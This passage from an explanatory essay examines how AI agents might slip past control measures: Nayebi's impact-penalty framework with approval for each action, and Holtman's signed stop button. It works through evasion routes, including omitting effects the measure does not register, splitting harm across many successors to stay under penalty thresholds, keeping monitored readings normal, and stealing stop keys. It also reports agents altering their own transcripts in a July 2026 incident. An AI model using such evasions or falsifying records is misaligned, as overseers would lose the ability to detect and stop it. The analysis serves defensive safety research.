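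Nayebi's agent has more safeguards, because it needs approval for every action and cannot lie. Nayebi recognises that it can still omit something important, and relies on the fourth objective to prevent omissions that lead to irreversible harm. The agent considers the truthful messages with the least impact registered by that objective, and picks the one that should lead to the best result for its task, given the person's likely response. If a plan has a large effect that the fourth objective does not register, the agent has no reason to mention it, and the person may approve the plan.

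Whether this can happen depends on how the fourth objective measures impact. In a later version of the paper, from 2026, Nayebi defines the impact as

(1/k) × Σ |expected uᵢ if the agent does nothing − expected uᵢ after its action|

where u₁ to u_k are auxiliary goals, each scored from 0 to 1, and the comparison covers a single step. Although Nayebi calls this a form of AUP, each uᵢ is a function of the state of the world, so the formula compares a list of expected quantities, much like Armstrong's "twenty billion questions". An action that leaves all k expectations unchanged has no impact by this measure, however much else it changes.

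Averaging also weakens the measure. If there are 1,000 auxiliary goals and an action completely changes one of them, the impact is only 0.001. If the task score again runs from −1 to 1, designers would need to weight the fourth objective more than 2,000 times as heavily as the task to make that change outweigh the task.

Inheritance solves the problem that Armstrong found with stepwise baselines, because a successor with the same five objectives incurs its own penalties even while its builder does nothing. But several successors might still divide an effect into parts too small to be penalized. When the smallest registered impacts are tiny, Nayebi suggests ignoring any impact below a threshold. With a threshold of 0.01, a hundred successors could each cause an impact just under 0.01 without penalty, and if their effects added up, the total would be nearly 1, the largest value the formula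 allows.

The first version of Nayebi's paper described the framework as implementable. The later version says the framework is not a ready-made solution for current language models and researchers still have to learn how to estimate the five objectives in practice.

### Inspecting the successor itself

People could examine the successor's design, resources and actions instead of measuring the world. A successor that keeps markets and power grids on their expected course needs some way to influence them, and often information about them. An inspector who found either could ask what it was for, even if every market and grid looked normal.

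The inspector would first have to know that the successor existed. Nayebi's model includes a complete list of running agents, with a description of each. The operator of a data centre could keep a similar list, because every program there needs the operator's hardware. But the list might not show which agents were working together, since agents can build on what others have left behind, as some did in July 2026. Outside the data centre, the inspector would also need records of what the agent had bought, whom it had paid and which machines it could control.

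These records must not pass through the agent or its successor. Agents in the July incident altered some of their own transcripts, and a successor's account of its actions would be no more trustworthy. Electricity meter readings and suppliers' invoices are harder for a successor to change, provided they reach the inspector by a separate route.

The inspector may also learn little from a description of the design. If the successor is a large neural network, the inspector could have a copy of every weight and still not know what the network will do in a new situation. Limits on the successor's equipment are easier to verify. For example, an inspector can confirm that a crane has no network connection and that cutting its power will stop it, without understanding the software that steers it.

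Holtman describes a stop button that could help with successors nobody has found. A control centre regularly sends the agent a message permitting it to continue, signed with a secret key, and the agent treats a missing message as an order to stop. If every successor's hardware worked this way, people could stop a successor without knowing where it was. Holtman also suggests making components with built-in stop functions the cheapest on the market, so that an agent would normally choose them for its successors.

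An agent might still steal the key or make its own components. Both would use resources, and an inspector could look for that too. The people in the control centre would also have to inspect each successor before renewing its permission. If they renewed it whenever the usual readings looked normal, a successor that kept those readings normal could run forever.
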